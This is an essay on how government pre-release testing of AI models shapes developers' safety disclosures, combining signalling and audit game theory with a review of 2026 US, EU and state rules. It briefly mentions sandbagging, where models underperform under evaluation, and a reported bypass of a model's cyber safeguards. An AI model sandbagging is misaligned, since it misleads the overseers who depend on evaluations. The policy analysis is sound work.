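# How government testing of AI models before release affects what developers disclose about safety

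## What developers know, what they say and what governments can check

Pre-release testing by government means that a public body, or someone working for it, examines an AI model before its developer puts it on the market. By then the developer has run its own tests and has usually published something about them, such as a safety report, some scores, or a promise about what it will do if the risks turn out to be serious. The government has to decide whether to believe what the developer published, ignore it, or pay for a test of its own. Such a test counts as an audit if it yields information independent of the developer's statements. A developer that expects an audit may publish more beforehand, for fear of being caught withholding something, or less, because the government will find out anyway.

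Developers know more about their models than outsiders do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, reports that outsiders mostly do not know which data went into training, what safety problems came up during development or how the model did on internal evaluations. Leading companies also use more capable systems internally than any available to the public. Companies keep some of this secret for legitimate reasons, such as intellectual property and security, and some to hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. Competition adds another motive, because a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

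Published material closes only part of this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such material rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation. Readers also usually cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Outside testers with private access mostly get it through individual contracts, and the developer has considerable influence over the timing and scope of their work and what they may publish.

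Developers also have limited knowledge of their models. Evaluations often mismeasure what they are meant to measure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and models sometimes perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A company can therefore be sincerely wrong about its model, and an audit may find a danger that nobody was hiding. The simplest economic models leave out this possibility by assuming that the developer knows whether its AI model is safe. Economists call that private knowledge the developer's type.

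### What a government should believe

Take 100 models awaiting release, 80 of them safe and 20 unsafe. The government knows these proportions but cannot tell the models apart, so its prior belief, the one it holds before anybody speaks, is that any given model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Now suppose that every developer with a safe model publishes a clean safety report, and that half of those with unsafe models do the same. The government sees 90 clean reports, of which 10 come from unsafe developers. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe:

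Suppose a developer has a 20% prior chance of being unsafe, an unsafe developer has a 50% chance of publishing a clean report, and the overall chance of a clean report is 90%. The chance that a developer is unsafe despite publishing a clean report is then (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 11%.

This 11% is the government's interim belief, meaning its belief after the disclosure and before any audit. The ten developers who published nothing have revealed which kind of developer they are by not publishing.

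Suppose next that the government audits the 90 models with clean reports, using a test that flags 90% of unsafe models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. It flags 17 models, 9 of them unsafe, and passes 73, of which one is unsafe. The government's posterior belief (its belief after seeing the result) that a model is unsafe is 53% for a flagged model and about 1.4% for one that passed. The average of these two figures, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 11%, the same as before the audit. In the lecture notes *The Value and Cost of Information*, Tamuz (2026) gives the general rule that the expected posterior always equals the belief held beforehand. Evidence therefore spreads beliefs out but cannot move them in a chosen direction on average, at least if the government understands how the evidence came about.

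The same numbers can be used to calculate the audit's value if releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 100 and holding back a safe one causes a loss of 30. The government should then allow the release of any model whose chance of being unsafe is below 23%. Without an audit, it allows all 90 models with clean reports, at an expected loss of 11.1 per model. With the audit, it holds back the flagged models and the expected loss falls to 3.8, so the audit is worth up to 7.3 per model. If no developer had published anything, the same audit would have been worth 15.6. Disclosure and audits both reduce uncertainty about whether a model is safe, so the more one reduces it, the less the other is usually worth to the government.

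So far the developers' behaviour has been an assumption. Game theorists ask which behaviour can last when each side anticipates the other, and their standard answer is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, sets out three conditions for it. Every type of developer says whatever serves it best, given how the government will react. The government acts in its own best interest, given its beliefs. It forms those beliefs by Bayes' rule after any statement that developers make in equilibrium.

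Suppose an immediate release is worth 10 to any developer, and a binding safety commitment costs a safe developer 4 and an unsafe one 12. In one equilibrium, only safe developers commit, because an unsafe developer that copied them would incur a cost of 12 to gain 10. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the two types act differently and the government can tell them apart. If the commitment cost an unsafe developer only 6, it would gain by copying, and the separating equilibrium would no longer hold. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike, so the government learns nothing and keeps its prior of 20%, which is low enough for release on the figures above. Both types may stay silent, or both may bear the cost of committing because each expects the government to treat silence as evidence that a developer is unsafe.

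In the textbook chapter *Signalling*, Rasmusen (2005) stresses how much depends on such beliefs about actions that nobody takes in equilibrium. The same game can have several equilibria, and one can be worse for everyone than another. A claim that audits raise or lower disclosure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which equilibria are being compared.

### Four kinds of statement

What a developer's words are worth depends on what stops it from lying.

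A launch announcement that promises to slow down if risks grow, with no penalty for breaking the promise, is what economists call cheap talk. If the developer wants approval however safe its model is, such talk conveys nothing in any equilibrium, as Wolitzky notes. When the interests of developer and government partly align, it can convey something. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the informed party then reports only a range within which the truth lies. Suppose safety is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the developer wants the government to treat its model as 0.1 safer than it is. With the quadratic losses that Wolitzky uses, the developer can credibly convey at most whether its model's safety is below or above 0.3. If that gap of 0.1 grows to 0.25, the developer can't credibly convey even that. An audit can make a developer's statements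 more than cheap talk, but only if misreporting carries a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives random tax audits as an example of such a check.

A costly signal is an observable act that is less burdensome for a safe developer than for an unsafe one. A brief on AI from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines costly signals more loosely, as statements or actions that bring the sender political, reputational or financial losses if it backs down. Its examples include public commitments to test and evaluate models. This definition omits the difference in burden between safe and unsafe developers. That difference is essential in Rasmusen's account of Michael Spence's work on education as a signal, where education tells people apart only because it is more burdensome for the less able. A flat registration fee costs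 safe and unsafe developers the same, so paying it shows little except that a developer has the money. A commitment to withhold a model that fails a stated test is a better signal, because a safe developer seldom expects to have to honour it. Audits can strengthen such signals by making a false commitment riskier for an unsafe developer, but they can also make the signals less necessary by giving a safe developer another, perhaps less expensive, way to prove itself.

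Hard evidence is information that a developer can withhold but cannot fake. A dangerous-capability test would qualify if the developer published the transcripts, the scoring method and the exact version of the model, so that the government could check the result. Many published scores are still closer to mere talk, given what Brundage and colleagues found missing from public material. When evidence is hard, the government should in theory treat silence as a sign of a worse result. The developer with the best result publishes, and the government thinks less of those that did not. The developer with the next best result then publishes to avoid that judgement, and so on. Economists call this unravelling, and Kartik contrasts it with the empty talk that the same conflict of interest produces when people can claim anything. An audit makes it harder to profit from hiding a bad result, but it can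 also remove the need for a developer with a good result to publish it.

In the fourth case, the developer fixes the design of an evaluation before anyone knows the result. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses which forensic tests to order and which questions to ask witnesses. The judge sees both the choice and the outcome. The prosecutor cannot lie, but the choice of tests still affects how often the judge convicts. The nearest AI example is the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how a company or regulator can name in advance a "tripwire" capability that would trigger the need for additional safeguards. Several developers have included such commitments in their safety frameworks. The example fits only loosely, because naming a capability does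 not settle which test will detect it or how hard the testers must try. If the developer is also allowed to withhold a bad result, this becomes the case of hard evidence that it can choose not to disclose. When a developer does fix its test in advance, the prospect of an audit affects which test it chooses, because a lenient test is no longer attractive if passing it only prompts the government to look further.

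A company may use all four kinds of statement when it launches one model. The same audit can then make the company's promises more credible while discouraging it from making a costly commitment, so audits have no single effect on disclosure.

### Optional for whom?

Who decides whether the audit happens matters just as much. A mandatory audit takes place whatever the developer says or wants. With a discretionary audit, the government decides after seeing what the developer has disclosed. An opt-in audit takes place only if the developer agrees. People call both discretionary and opt-in audits "optional", but the incentives they create are nearly opposite. Under a discretionary regime, a developer can try to avoid or prompt an audit through its disclosure, which shapes what the government believes when it decides. Under an opt-in regime, the developer's answer is itself a disclosure, and a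 refusal may count against it.

Unlike a mandatory audit, a discretionary one may also not be a credible threat. If developers' statements perfectly distinguished safe developers from unsafe ones, the government would learn nothing from an audit and have no reason to pay for one. But if it never audits, an unsafe developer may be able to copy a safe one's statements without being caught. The threat of an audit can deter this only if the government would still want to carry out the audit or has committed itself to doing so.

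The major American developers let the Commerce Department's testing centre see models before release under agreements that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes as voluntary. Developers can therefore choose whether to take part, and the government can choose whether to test. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration has not published the testing framework it finalised in August.

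A regulator with the legal power to compel disclosure may also depend on the developer's cooperation in practice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how this can happen with models that companies use only internally. To establish that a law covers a developer, the regulator needs facts such as the model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it, but it may have no authority to demand them until it has established that the law applies. Requiring developers to register themselves would solve this problem. A similar problem arises when reviewers depend on developers for access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which deals with private bodies that would check AI systems under a public mandate, quotes the criticism that reviews limited to what the developer chooses to show amount to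 "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Such reviews add little that is independent of the developer, so they are hardly audits.

### Three results to keep apart

An audit can change how much developers disclose, how much the government ends up knowing, and who is better off. These effects can move in different directions.

Disclosure is measured by how far the developer's statements alone move the government from its prior belief to its interim belief. An audit crowds out disclosure if it leads developers to disclose less, and crowds it in if it leads them to disclose more.

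The government's final knowledge depends on both disclosure and audits, and comparing two bodies of evidence requires a standard. Under the usual standard, from the statistician David Blackwell, one source is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. For example, an audit report is more informative than a copy in which an official has replaced every fifth verdict with a coin toss. Blackwell proved, as Tamuz explains, that this is equivalent to the first source being at least as useful as the second to anyone making any decision. Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. Suppose one audit flags every unsafe model and half the safe ones, while another flags half the unsafe models and no safe ones. A government that mainly fears missing a danger will prefer the first audit, and one that mainly fears blocking good products will prefer the second.

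Auditing can leave the government knowing less about which models are safe if it leads developers to disclose less. Suppose 20 of 100 models are unsafe. If safe developers commit and unsafe ones do not, the government can identify all 20 unsafe models without testing any. Now suppose it audits every model with the imperfect test described above, and developers respond by dropping their commitments. The test flags 26 models, 8 of them safe, and passes 74, 2 of them unsafe. With a perfect test, the government would still identify every unsafe model despite the same loss of disclosure. The quality of available audits therefore matters a great deal. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, with only the top level able to rule out serious deception by the company, and judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

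Better information does not make everyone better off, either. Separation helps safe developers and hurts unsafe ones, and the safe ones may have to give up a lot to send the signals that set them apart. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs a game in which an AI system sees a defender's private type and may announce it before an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor one and none. The defender seems to gain an informed ally but can expect to do worse than if the system did not exist, because the system cannot credibly promise to withhold what it has seen. Blackwell's ranking does not rule this out, because it applies to one person facing a fixed decision, while in a game the other players adjust.

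If developers publish less because officials can test models themselves, the government may become better informed while the public learns less. Users, insurers and investors read what developers publish, and they may never see a confidential audit.

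## How governments get to test models before release

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union do not require their officials to test every advanced AI model before release. On paper, American and British officials need a developer's agreement to test its model. EU officials can insist on a test but have no duty to carry one out. The US government changed its testing arrangements several times in 2026 and keeps the rules of the newest one secret.

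### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name under which it signed its current agreements, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the announcement of the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024.

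In May 2026 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, or about two a month since the first agreements. The total may include assessments made after release, since the agreements cover those too.

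The tests concern national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out CAISI's current remit, which stresses cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Testers can work in classified settings, and developers often give them versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions measures what a model can do once someone has bypassed its safeguards. This is a good way to check a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability, but it reveals little about whether the safeguards will hold.

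NIST's announcement doesn't mention a waiting period or a power to block a release. According to the announcement, the results are meant to inform voluntary improvements by the developer and help the government understand AI better.

CAISI has little money and unsettled leadership. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It lost two directors in 2026, had no permanent one in November, and has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A developer that has signed an agreement may therefore still doubt that its models will be tested thoroughly, which would give it less reason to change what it discloses.

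Governments can test a model without the developer's agreement once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are published, because anyone can then run it. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. Such a test comes too late to inform the decision about release.

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. According to NIST, the British and American institutes have tested a model together before deployment. In late 2024 they published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so the results of voluntary tests do not always stay secret.

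### A voluntary review with secret rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The same section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

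Press accounts, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, usually describe this as access for up to 30 days before release. Under the order's wording, those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, not to the public. If the partners get the model 21 days before the public does, the government could have it 51 days before the public launch. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer could also offer only a few days.

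Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is over the threshold. The order allows it to ask, but asking is a small disclosure, because it suggests that the developer thinks its model might be dangerous.

The framework that the agencies finished in August tests offensive cyber capability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays further details that three sources leaked to Axios. They said the review covers only closed models, takes place in secure environments and limits the developer's employees in using the new model for 30 days. If those sources are right, the review would hinder research at a developer that relies on its newest model for that work. A developer that planned to publish its model's weights would avoid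 the review, even though it could not withdraw them once published.

The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its access to American models.

CBS News reported in September that neither the companies nor the administration has to release the results of a review or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model. The government knows which developers declined a review and can think worse of them for it. Customers and investors cannot distinguish a developer that declined from one that took part and kept quiet, so refusing may not hurt a developer's reputation with them much.

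### Export controls and the licensing argument

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different power against Anthropic. Three days earlier, the company had publicly released its model Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some queries to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, or left them unanswered (Paul, Weiss, 2026). Amazon researchers then reportedly bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to prevent.

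On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control directive, quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, that required it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. According to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

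According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic disputed the danger, replying that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were a last resort after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

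Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department when the directive arrived, so such an agreement does not guarantee that a developer's model will stay on the market.

Two weeks later, after OpenAI previewed the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models to the government, officials asked the company to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI had planned to release the models to everyone on 26 June but gave only the partners access that day. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited one.

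Adam Conner argued in Lawfare in October that this is licensing in practice, having set out the reasoning in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner argues that no single step creates a licensing system, but that together the steps do. The executive order calls the review voluntary, but Conner sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to any developer that declines a request. Conner's main evidence that the threat works is that OpenAI complied two weeks later and then received official approval for the wider launch. The administration can also favour one company over another, and because the criteria are secret, outsiders could not tell.

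Conner is persuasive about the pressure on developers, but the legal position is less clear. Under an ordinary licensing law, releasing a product without approval is an offence, and applicants can read the criteria. An American developer may still release a model without review, but it then risks an order it can hardly predict. There are also only two cases so far, and in one of them, the directive against Fable 5 followed reports of a flaw in a model already on sale. Conner accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* also accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but objects to the secrecy.

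A government learns more from a developer's consent to testing when the developer could have refused without penalty. Developers with something to hide are then more likely to refuse, so consent counts in a developer's favour. But if developers might lose weeks of sales by refusing, those with unsafe models will consent too, and the government learns little from consent and has to rely on the test.

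### The EU's power to test

The EU's AI Act places the first duty to test on the developer. Under Article 55, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" has to evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

Article 92 also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, conduct its own evaluation of a model. It may do so to check compliance when the information obtained from the developer is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These evaluations are discretionary, but a developer that discloses too little gives the AI Office a reason to conduct one.

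The Act allows a developer to put its model on the market without waiting for such a test. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If it finds a serious problem, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations such as supplying misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation.

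Much of what developers prepare under the EU AI Act stays out of public view. Of their copyright policies, training data summaries and technical documentation, Article 53 requires developers to publish only the summaries. They give the technical documentation to the AI Office on request. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes the duties more broadly, as publishing all three.

### Laws that require disclosure

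California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates what developers disclose but does not provide for government testing. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The requirement to publish at release does not cover models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable they are.

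SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own safety framework.

However, the $1 million penalty is small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for every developer large enough to face it. Under the EU's 3% limit, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe $300 million.

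A penalty also deters only if somebody can discover the violation. California runs no tests of its own, so it has to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, and evidence from elsewhere. A federal audit could produce such evidence, but Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure requirements and does not provide for sharing results with the states. An unsafe developer might therefore mislead the public in its safety report even though federal testers know the report is misleading.

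New York's RAISE Act imposes similar disclosure duties from 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The penalty for failing to report or for making false statements is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

These state laws may not remain the main source of disclosure duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI has proposed writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into a federal law that would override state law. The proposal would make disclosure duties uniform and strengthen CAISI as the government's tester.

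Developers have also promised more checks of their own. On 30 September 2026 the White House released an accord signed by the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes terms that include internal controls and assessments by an independent outside auditor. Because the auditor works for the company, these assessments do not give the government its own test. The Associated Press reports that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them, and that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord. The accord is not a law, but a false public statement about these controls could violate SB 53 if it concerned catastrophic risk.

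The table classifies each arrangement by who can make a test happen. None is a mandatory audit.

| Arrangement | Kind of audit | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Opt-in | Some in 2024; CAISI had stopped publishing by late 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 framework | Opt-in on paper, with pressure to accept | No duty to publish results or confirm participation |
| Export-control directive of June 2026 | No audit; a restriction after release | No specific threat disclosed |
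| UK AI Security Institute | Opt-in | Some |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Discretionary | No general duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | No audit; mandatory disclosure | Developers publish summaries of their own assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No audit; mandatory disclosure | Developers publish their own safety information |

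## Costly safety commitments when the government can audit

A binding safety commitment signals safety only if unsafe developers would not gain by copying it. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education and wages, the sender also chooses how large a signal to send. Suppose that any developer gains 1 if the government treats its model as safe instead of unsafe. The developer can strengthen its commitment, for example by promising to pass more or harder tests before release. An unsafe developer loses y from a commitment of strength y, because it would often have to hold its model back, while a safe developer loses only y/2. At strength 1, an unsafe developer would lose as much by copying as it would gain. Safe developers therefore commit at strength 1, unsafe ones make no commitment, and the government can tell them apart. Each safe developer gives up 0.5 of its gain and keeps the remaining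 0.5.

Economists call this the least-cost separating equilibrium, because unsafe developers would find any weaker commitment worth copying. The cost to each safe developer stays the same even when unsafe developers are rare. If 99 out of 100 developers are safe, all 99 still bear a cost of 0.5 each to distinguish themselves from the unsafe one. An audit might distinguish them at a lower cost.

### When an audit is worth its cost

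Bester, Lang and Li (2021), in *Signaling versus Auditing*, add audits to Spence's labour market model, in which workers choose how much education to get and employers compete for them by posting wages. An employer can then pay to learn an applicant's true productivity before hiring.

In the AI version of the game, a developer first learns whether its model is safe. It then chooses a commitment or accepts the terms that the government gives to unsafe developers. The government announces the terms it will offer at each level of commitment, and the developer applies for them. Finally, the government decides whether to audit, at a cost of k, and whether to grant the application. It cannot commit in advance to auditing. An audit always reveals whether the model is safe, and a developer that fails one gets the terms for unsafe developers and also loses something from the delay.

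Better terms might mean an earlier release or fewer conditions. We assume for now that the government offers the best terms it can without losing on average, as competition forces the employers in the paper to do.

Let m be the government's interim belief that an applicant is safe, and D the difference in value between a safe developer and an unsafe one, which is 1 in this example. If the government grants applications without auditing, it can afford terms worth only the average value of the applicants. A safe developer then loses (1 − m)D, because the government cannot distinguish it from the unsafe ones. If the government audits, it grants the good terms only to safe developers, but it has to audit 1/m applicants on average to find each one. Finding a safe developer therefore costs k/m, which the government takes out of the terms. Auditing allows better terms when k/m is less than (1 −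 m)D, which is the same as

k < m(1 − m)D.

The right-hand side peaks at a quarter of D when m is one half and falls to zero as the government becomes certain either way, so the government never runs an audit that costs more than a quarter of D. With D = 1 and k = 0.16, the government audits when its belief is between 0.2 and 0.8. At a belief of 0.5, a safe developer loses 0.32 if the government audits and 0.5 if it does not. At 0.9, the developer loses about 0.18 with audits and 0.10 without them, so the government does not audit.

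In Spence's equilibrium, the government can already tell from a developer's commitment whether the developer is safe, so it would learn nothing from an audit. It will therefore audit only if some safe and some unsafe developers make the same commitment, or if some of both make no commitment.

The government also cannot audit all the developers in such a group. An unsafe developer that was certain to be caught would not apply, so the government would be paying for audits that never found anything. If it audited none of them, a safe developer could set itself apart by making a slightly stronger commitment that unsafe ones would not copy. The government therefore audits at random, which it is willing to do only if it expects to do equally well whether or not it audits. At k = 0.16 that happens at a belief of 0.2 or 0.8, and Bester and colleagues show that only the higher belief can last, given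 an assumption about beliefs explained in the next part.

At a belief of 0.8, a safe developer that makes no commitment gets terms worth 0.8. It loses 0.2 this way, less than the 0.5 it would lose by making the full commitment, so when audits are cheap it does not commit.

### How many developers still commit

How large the displacement is depends on how many developers are safe. In an example with 200 developers, failing an audit carries a penalty of 0.2 on top of the lost terms.

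If 100 of 200 developers are safe, all 100 apply without making any commitment. If all the unsafe developers applied too, the government would put the probability that an applicant is safe at 0.5 and would audit everybody. So only 25 of the unsafe developers apply, which raises that probability to 0.8, since 100 of the 125 applicants are safe. The other 75 accept the terms for unsafe developers. The government audits 80% of applicants, which is just enough to make an unsafe developer indifferent about applying, because it has a one-in-five chance of gaining 0.8 and a four-in-five chance of losing 0.2. With only a few developers, these shares become probabilities, so each unsafe developer applies with a 25% chance.

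If 180 of the 200 are safe, they cannot all apply without a commitment, because the belief would then be 0.9 and the government would not audit. Instead, 80 of them apply without a commitment, alongside the 20 unsafe ones, and the belief is again 0.8. The remaining 100 make a commitment of strength 0.4. This lowers their payoff by 0.2 but gets them the full terms, so they do as well as the 80 who made none. The government audits one in five of the developers that made no commitment. An unsafe developer can then expect 0.6, the same as it would get by copying the weaker commitment.

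| 200 developers | Half safe, no audits possible | Half safe, audits at 0.16 | 90% safe, no audits possible | 90% safe, audits at 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developers that commit | 100, at strength 1 | None | 180, at strength 1 | 100, at strength 0.4 |
| Net gain of a safe developer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected gain of an unsafe developer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Audits | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
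| Unsafe developers the government accepts | 0 | 5 | 0 | 16 |

In both cases, developers disclose less when the government can audit. The government now misses some unsafe developers, although it could identify all of them when it had no way to audit. It misses more when most developers are safe, because it then audits so few.

If an audit cost 0.09 instead of 0.16, the government would audit whenever its belief that a developer is safe was between 0.1 and 0.9. With half the developers safe, about 11 of the 100 unsafe ones would apply and two would get through. With 90% safe, no developer would still make a commitment. Bester and colleagues prove that the outcome approaches the one under full information as the cost of auditing falls to zero, by which time no developer commits.

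Commitments that cost a safe developer very little survive cheap audits. Suppose the full commitment cost a safe developer 0.1 instead of 0.5, and still cost an unsafe one 1. Audits would then displace it only if they cost less than 0.09. A promise to withhold a model that fails a particular test may cost a safe developer this little. A promise to delay every release by several months costs much more, so government testing is more likely to displace it.

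The evidence for the model outside AI is indirect. Bester and colleagues point out that workers who look alike on paper often earn very different wages, as their model predicts when an employer's checks miss some unproductive workers. They also expect sellers to offer fewer warranties where buyers can inspect the goods, and cite mixed findings on whether warranties signal quality. Both patterns fit the model but could have other causes.

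### What the government makes of a missing commitment

Whether audits displace commitments depends on what the government would think of a developer that behaved unexpectedly. Suppose everyone expects safe developers to commit at strength 1, and the government takes anything weaker as proof that a developer is unsafe. No safe developer will then risk a weaker commitment. The government has no reason to audit, and Spence's outcome still holds even if audits cost almost nothing.

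Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows such pessimism, and so does Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, the usual test of whether beliefs are plausible. Under that criterion, the government should treat an unexpected action as certain proof of safety if a safe developer would gain from being believed safe and an unsafe one would lose even if believed. But a government that is certain a developer is safe does not audit it, so the criterion never accounts for audits.

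Bester and colleagues therefore adapt a stronger criterion from Bester and Ritzberger's *Strategic pricing, signalling, and costly information acquisition* (2001), in which a monopolist sets a price and buyers can pay to find out what the product is worth. The stronger criterion also considers unexpected actions that would leave the government in doubt.

Suppose a developer makes a commitment of strength 0.1 when the government expected strength 1, and the government estimates a 0.7 chance that the developer is safe. The government would then audit. A safe developer would pass and end up with about 0.72, more than the 0.5 it gets from the full commitment. An unsafe developer would fail and be worse off than if it had not tried this. Since only a safe developer could gain, the government's estimate should not fall below 0.7. Safe developers can work this out, so they abandon the full commitment.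 If audits cost less than a threshold (0.25 in this example), the only remaining equilibrium is the one with random audits.

The prediction therefore holds for a government that would audit a developer that made no commitment before judging it unsafe. A government with an established reputation for treating a missing commitment as proof of danger could keep developers making commitments even when tests are cheap. It would still identify every unsafe developer, but commitments would continue to cost each safe developer 0.5, compared with 0.2 under audits.

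### Who gains, and whom the government audits

When nine developers in ten are safe, audits make even the unsafe ones better off. With audits, safe developers distinguish themselves through a weaker commitment, which costs less to copy. Unsafe developers will copy it unless the terms available without a commitment are worth at least as much to them as copying would be. Their expected payoff therefore rises from zero to 0.6. Bester and colleagues find that both types gain more as audits get cheaper, as long as some safe developers still commit.

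The employers in the paper lose nothing by this, because the wages they offer already allow for the unproductive workers they will hire by mistake. But the 16 unsafe developers that the government accepts in the example could harm third parties in ways that no change in the terms would make up for. The public may therefore lose even though every type of developer gains.

The government in this case audits only developers that made no commitment. Those that committed get the best terms without an examination, because only safe developers find the commitment worth making. Older work on regulation has the opposite pattern. In *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, a regulator sets a firm's prices without knowing its costs, and the best policy is to audit when the firm reports high costs. The firm benefits from overstating its costs and sacrifices nothing by reporting high ones,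 so the regulator has to check the claim that would benefit the firm most. A costly safety commitment needs less checking because an unsafe developer would lose too much by making it.

The EU's rules for the AI Office put pressure on developers that hold back information, but an alert from the scientific panel could also concern a developer that has promised a great deal.

### Staying silent to show confidence

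When there are two types of developer, a safe one skips the commitment because that saves money. The safest of three types may skip it to avoid looking insecure, a behaviour economists call countersignalling.

Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, illustrate it with a job interview. Applicants have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 or 900 to the employer, and low and high applicants are equally common. Medium and high applicants had good grades and can mention them, but a low applicant who claimed good grades would risk being caught in a lie. The employer also hears from a former boss, who always recommends high applicants, never recommends low ones and recommends half of the medium ones.

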